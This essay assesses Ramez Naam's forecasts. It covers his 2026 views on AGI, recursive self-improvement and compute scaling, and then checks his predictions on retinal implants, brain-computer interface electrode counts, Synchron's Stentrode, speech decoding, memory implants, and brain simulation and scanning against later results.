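A model's statements about its feelings can't settle whether it is sentient. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so they would produce such descriptions whether or not they had any experiences. Skill can't settle the question either because, as Naam argues, machines keep doing things we thought required sentience. But it doesn't follow that present systems feel nothing. Nobody intended to make them sentient, but as Hertling pointed out, human sentience also evolved without anyone intending it.

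### What Naam says now

Naam returned to the subject in 2026 with "Contrarian Views on the State of AI", a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico, followed by other talks, podcast interviews and essays. His main conclusions haven't changed since 2014. He argues that AGI isn't here, because models lack core abilities that people have, and that self-improvement is unlikely to run away to superintelligence. He also still thinks, as he did in 2015, that no single machine will get far ahead of the rest. In his write-up of the Foresight talk, he counts 14 changes of the most capable model in twelve months, among four companies, and puts the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) about three months behind. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026), he also prefers many competing AIs to one perfect one on political grounds. He thinks the fear of runaway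 AI rests on unproven assumptions, whereas a century of history shows the danger of concentrated power.

Naam's reasons have changed a great deal. In 2015 he saw "a huge lack of incentive" to build sentient AI, and in 2026 he sees "incredible incentives" driving AI in general forward. The two statements are compatible, but the lack of incentive for sentience was his main reason for expecting little work on strong AI, and he no longer uses it. His argument about know-how has narrowed to the claim that superintelligence will need new algorithms and that making present models bigger won't be enough. Neither the write-up of the Foresight talk nor the outline of the March talk mentions the 2014 posts or explains the change.

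The most important new reason is diminishing returns to computing power. According to the outline of Naam's March talk, intelligence is roughly the logarithm of computing power. This is much harsher than the N² rule of 2014, under which doubling intelligence took only four times the work. If each doubling of computing power adds one point of intelligence, going from 10 points to 20 takes 1,024 times as much computing power.

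A harsher rule doesn't by itself predict a slowdown, however. Naam says that the computing power used in training triples every 18 months, or doubles about once a year, so intelligence should rise by a steady point a year while that continues. His case for a slowdown therefore depends on that growth ending. He thinks it may, because the big cloud companies were spending 60% to 90% of their free cash flow on AI while AI revenue covered only about a tenth of the cost. Losses or debt might force them to pull back after one more doubling of spending. Better algorithms would get around this limit, though, because halving the computing power a method needs has the same effect as doubling the computing power available.

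In September Naam wrote that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His model comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR (2026) describes the paper, which two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists, as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. If a loop sustains itself when each unit of improvement leads to one more, Naam's estimate means that each unit leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 of another, and the loop adds between 11% and 25% in total to what people and extra computers achieve. This estimate is a big advance on an exponent borrowed from chemistry, because new measurements can change it. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

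Some of those data arrived within weeks. In September he argued, among other things, that there was no sign of acceleration, and in November METR reported the doubling of pace at Anthropic. That could still be consistent with a weak loop, in which AI speeds up research only while people keep adding chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a similar view, as Smith summarizes them: progress has accelerated, but each unit of it costs more than the last. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several forecasters, among them Patel and the AI Futures Project, who revised their expectations in the opposite direction after METR's report.

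Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites figures from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. Naam takes this as evidence that more AI activity yields much smaller gains in useful work. But the count doesn't measure the quality of the experiments, and a shortage of chips to run them on would limit their number however capable the AI was.

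In the same essay he argues that large teams of agents solve many problems faster but do little for harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. The Navier–Stokes proof is a possible counterexample because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents, as Smith notes in introducing the essay. The proof also counts against the claim in Naam's March outline that AI fails on novel problems, although Naam had allowed that AI does better in narrow fields where, as in mathematics, a machine can check its own answers. His argument about large teams depends on whether a large swarm gets further than a hundred agents would, which a single success can't show.

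## Brain implants and uploading: the forecasts and the results

Naam was more hopeful about connecting computers to brains than about computers that think for themselves, and he gave dates for several of his forecasts on the subject.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close to a neuron can pick up the change in voltage each time it fires. To read a movement, researchers ask a paralyzed person to attempt it, record which neurons fire, and train software to recognize the pattern. The software can then move a cursor whenever the pattern recurs. An electrode can also write by releasing a small current that makes the neurons around its tip fire. This is cruder than reading because the current sets off whatever cells are nearby, but it can still be very useful. In *Re-Wiring the Brain*, Naam gives the example of the cochlear implant, which has 22 electrodes for an auditory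 nerve of about 30,000 fibers but lets deaf people hold conversations.

In that 2012 article, Naam also names two barriers, low bandwidth and surgery. His example of low bandwidth is Jens Naumann, who had lost both eyes and received an implant in his visual cortex in 2002 that let him see a grid of 16 by 16 pixels. Naam thought this was amazing, but not something a sighted person would switch to. He doesn't mention that Naumann later lost this vision. In a 2014 post quoted in Gizmodo's *Those brain implants may be trickier than you realized*, Naam called surgery the biggest barrier. The two barriers are linked because electrodes record best among the neurons, and getting them there usually means opening the skull.

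### Retinal implants

In 2012, dozens of people had tried retinal implants, which stimulate the cells at the back of the eye. Naam wrote that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people might be wearing them a decade later.

The leading device was the Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight. It had 60 electrodes, and American regulators approved it in 2013. About 350 people received one before the company dropped it in 2019, leaving them with hardware that nobody would repair or upgrade. Even with rival devices included, the total in 2022 was in the hundreds, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least ten.

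The visual implant was approved within months of Naam's article, but it cost about $150,000 and let people see little more than patches of light and the outlines of things. Over the same decade, the number of cochlear implants grew from Naam's figure of 200,000 to more than a million. A couple of dozen electrodes can carry intelligible speech, but 60 points of light are too few for a useful picture. Naam had already identified this limit, which was the main reason his forecast failed.

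A better device, PRIMA, has since appeared. It is a chip two millimeters square that surgeons slide under the retina. Its 378 pixels work like tiny solar cells, turning infrared images from a pair of glasses into current. In a European trial whose results came out in October 2025, 38 people with advanced macular degeneration received the chip. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could read substantially smaller letters than before. Some can now read words again, using the zoom in the glasses. This is the first strong evidence that a retinal implant can restore reading, but it came three years after Naam's date.

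### How many electrodes

Naam (2015) wrote that existing brain implants "suck", most fundamentally because of their low bandwidth. The most electrodes implanted in a human brain at that time was 256. The main American companies now compare as follows.

| Company | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | In the cortex, on flexible threads | 1,024 | More than 30 |
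| Precision Neuroscience | On the surface of the brain | 1,024 per film | Dozens, mostly during other brain surgery |
| Paradromics | In the cortex | 421 | First long-term recipient in June 2026 |
| Synchron | In a vein beside the cortex | 16 | 10 |

The record is higher than the figure in the table. In 2024 Precision laid four of its films on one patient's brain during an operation, for a total of 4,096 electrodes. That is 16 times the 2015 record, or a doubling about every 27 months. In 2017 Naam was looking forward to an implant planned by DARPA, the American military's research agency, that could communicate with a million neurons. At the pace since 2015, reaching a million electrodes would take until about 2042, though this is a weak projection because it relies on only two data points.

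Electrode counts can also mislead. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first recipient slipped out of the brain within weeks, and engineers recovered the lost performance by rewriting the software. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second on its *Platform* page, but that figure comes from sheep listening to tones. Its evidence for what it calls four years of stable recording comes from two sheep.

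All of these devices are still for patients. In November 2026 American regulators let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental. Evidence of safety is also limited. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed implants in the cortex, on its surface and in veins. The studies were small, some counted the same patients, and long-term follow-up was incomplete. Tu warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe.

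### Through the blood vessels

Naam's favorite alternative to surgery came from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who proposed sliding a bundle of extremely fine wires into an artery and letting them branch out through the vessels of the brain. The wires would record and stimulate neurons through the vessel walls. Naam calculated that a million carbon nanotubes would fill only about 1% of the cross-section of the smallest capillary, which is the right order of magnitude for bare tubes one nanometer wide. But wires need insulation, and if it made each of them ten nanometers wide, the bundle's cross-section would be about four times that of a capillary five micrometers across. Naam also put the gain in bandwidth at nearly 10,000-fold, although a million divided by 256 is about 3,900.

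Synchron has shown that the route works, with a much simpler device. Without opening the skull, doctors push a metal mesh tube called the Stentrode through the jugular vein until it lies next to the motor cortex, where it springs open against the wall of the vein. The company's first human study began in 2019, and Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reviews the results. Ten people have received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. In the two trials, no one died or suffered lasting additional disability because of the device during the first year. Recipients have used it to open apps and type on an iPad.

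Placing the electrodes in a vein limits bandwidth, because the signal weakens as it passes through the vessel wall and the electrodes can go only where a large vein runs. A study of all ten recipients found that signals were stronger where the device covered more of the primary motor cortex. The second version has even fewer electrodes than the first, because Synchron prioritized making it wireless. In June 2026 the company was preparing a pivotal trial for that year, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). In November it stopped enrolling patients for the second version because of a problem with the lead that connects the mesh to its electronics. The company says it has found no danger to patients.

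A device can reach the brain through a blood vessel, as Llinás proposed, but this one has 16 electrodes rather than the million Naam hoped for.

Naam wanted high bandwidth without major surgery. In 2015 he wrote that the breakthroughs might take ten or twenty years, or decades, or more than a century. He was honest about not knowing, but the forecast is too vague to score, because arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2130 would both fit. It rules out only success before 2025, and there was none.

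Naam made more definite forecasts in a March 2017 interview with the podcaster Kent Bye. He said that only patients would get implants for the next ten to twenty years, a period that ends between 2027 and 2037. That has held so far. He also said that it would take a few decades of work before implants no longer required opening the skull. Taken literally, this forecast failed about two years later, when Synchron treated its first patient without opening the skull. But the context suggests he probably meant implants good enough for healthy people to want, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

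### Words out, memories in

In 2012 Naam described a team that was trying to let paralyzed people enter words into a computer by thinking them. He added that the same method might one day allow "digital telepathy" by sending the words to another person's brain.

The first half of this has largely come true for patients. Casey Harrell, who has the nerve disease ALS, received four small electrode arrays in 2023. When Harrell tries to speak, the implant records the brain's commands to the muscles, and software turns them into words. In a 2024 report, the system got 97.5% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. Harrell can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). The four arrays have 256 electrodes in total, the same number as the 2015 record.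 Much of the progress since then must have come from better electrode placement and better software, so bandwidth was less of a barrier to speech than Naam thought.

These systems mostly decode attempted speech, however, rather than thought. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked with her grandchildren by phone. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for her attempted and imagined speech. In a 2025 study of four people, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined sentences with up to 74% of words correct. But the participants were silently saying set sentences, and much of people's thinking isn't in sentences.

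The second half of the hope, putting thoughts into someone else's brain, has barely begun, and nobody has yet put a word there directly. Naam wrote in 2015 that people had already "emailed verbal thoughts back and forth". He was probably referring to a 2014 experiment in which someone in India imagined moving their hands or feet to signal ones and zeros. Magnetic pulses then made people in France see flashes of light that spelled out "hola" and "ciao". The link carried only the ones and zeros, at about two bits a minute. Another experiment that Naam described to Bye sent even less. When one professor thought about firing in a video game, a magnetic pulse made a colleague's finger twitch on the button.

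Writing information into the brain has got further with memory. In 2015 Naam said that human trials of a memory implant were starting that year, and they began at about that time. The volunteers had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, to find the source of their seizures. Each person saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. The researchers used software to identify which firing patterns in that person's hippocampus went with correct answers, then stimulated the same cells with those patterns while the person looked at a new image. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that this improved short-term memory by 37%.

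A larger study in 2024, with 14 people and a simpler method, was less encouraging. Stimulation significantly changed memory in only 22% of the combinations of person and type of image, and in about a third of those it made memory worse. Nearly all the gains were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This result gives little support to Naam's expectation that implants for repairing memory would lead to ones that improve healthy memory, as had happened in rats.

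### Simulating a brain

Uploading, or copying a human brain into a computer, requires a scan of that brain and enough computing power to simulate it. Engineers have come a long way toward digital minds without copying a brain, so uploading now matters mainly to people who want a copy of their own mind.

Naam estimated the computing power from a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he thought a cat has, which ran 600 times slower than real time. A human brain, at his figure of 100 billion neurons, has about 62 times as many. Multiplying the two gives a shortfall of 37,500. If computers get 100 times faster every ten years, closing that gap takes

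10 × log(37,500) / log(100) ≈ 23 years

Counting from 2012 or 2013, when Naam wrote the essay, gives 2035 or 2036, the early end of his 2035–2040 range. The simulation ran in 2009, and counting from then would give 2032.

A group led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM's laboratory in California built the simulation, which Naam mistakenly credited to IBM's "Blue Brain" project. Blue Brain was Henry Markram's project in Switzerland, which used an IBM computer. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called Modha's result a hoax. Modha's group had treated each neuron as a single point, without the branches on which real neurons receive and combine their inputs. The simulation matched a cat in the number of its parts, but it didn't reproduce a cat's wiring or behavior.

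Judged only by the number of neurons and the speed of the simulation, the forecast is on course, though it isn't due yet. In 2023 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons, the modern estimate for a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. At Naam's rate of progress, the same model would run in real time by about 2033. The fastest supercomputers have improved more slowly since 2013, by a factor of about 25 per decade, and at that rate it would do so between 2036 and 2038.

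Simulating neurons more realistically pushes the date back a long way. In 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and their branches. Simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds. Simulating a human brain in that detail, at full speed, would need about 275,000 times as much computing power, which would be available in about 2052 at Naam's rate and in the 2060s at the slower one. Naam recognized this problem in 2017, when he told Bye that a new finding about dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, might multiply the computing needed by 100. By his own arithmetic this adds ten years, but he didn't give a new date.

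### Scanning one

Naam's friend Kenneth Hayworth had built a machine that cuts preserved brain tissue into slices 30 nanometers thick and photographs them with an electron microscope. Naam wrote that the images were detailed enough to draw a complete wiring diagram of a particular person's brain. They were sharp enough, but producing enough of them has turned out to be the hard part. At the time, the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, was a worm with 302 neurons.

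The first connectome of an adult fruit fly followed in 2024. It has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the contacts between neurons. Software traced the cells, and people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. In 2025 another consortium published a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The data for a similar piece of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times bigger, so mapping one at the same resolution would require well over a million petabytes.

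All these methods destroy the tissue. Naam saw no sign that anyone would be able to image synapses in a living brain from outside within the next century. He estimated that each point in the sharpest scans contained around 10 million synapses. In 2024 French researchers published the first images of living people from an unusually powerful MRI scanner, with points 0.2 millimeters wide in slices a millimeter thick. At the density of synapses in the human sample, each point contains about six million. Physics gives another reason to think Naam is right, because MRI detects water molecules, which drift several micrometers during a measurement, and a synapse is less than one micrometer across. The forecast can't be fully judged until the 2110s, but it is among his safest.

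### What a simulation might leave out

Naam suspected that early uploads would come out subtly wrong, because simulations ignored so much of what real brains contain. The best evidence against this is a 2024 simulation by Philip Shiu and colleagues, built from the fly's connectome with very simple neurons, all of the same kind. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond and which of those the fly needs to start feeding. It did this without glia, detailed receptors or electric fields. But feeding is close to a reflex, so the result doesn't show that such a model would also get learning or mood right.

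The results from the worm are less encouraging, because biologists have had its wiring since 1986 and no simulation yet reproduces everything it does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release signaling molecules that reach cells they don't touch. This supports Naam's point about receptors, since a cell responds to such a molecule only if it has the right receptors, and an electron microscope image doesn't directly show which receptors a cell has. Faster computers won't supply that information, so scanners will have to record more than shape.

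His point about glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also looks stronger than it did, although he was wrong that they outnumber neurons, since the numbers are about equal. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming got them nowhere. Glial cells kept track of the failed attempts and eventually made the fish give up, so a copy of one of these fish without working glia would presumably have kept swimming.

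Electric fields seem the least serious of the three. Experiments on brain tissue have shown that weak fields can make a neuron fire earlier or later, so leaving them out of a simulation might matter. But the fields come from currents that a detailed simulation already calculates, and a scan records where every cell is. Including the fields would take more computing power but no new kind of scan.
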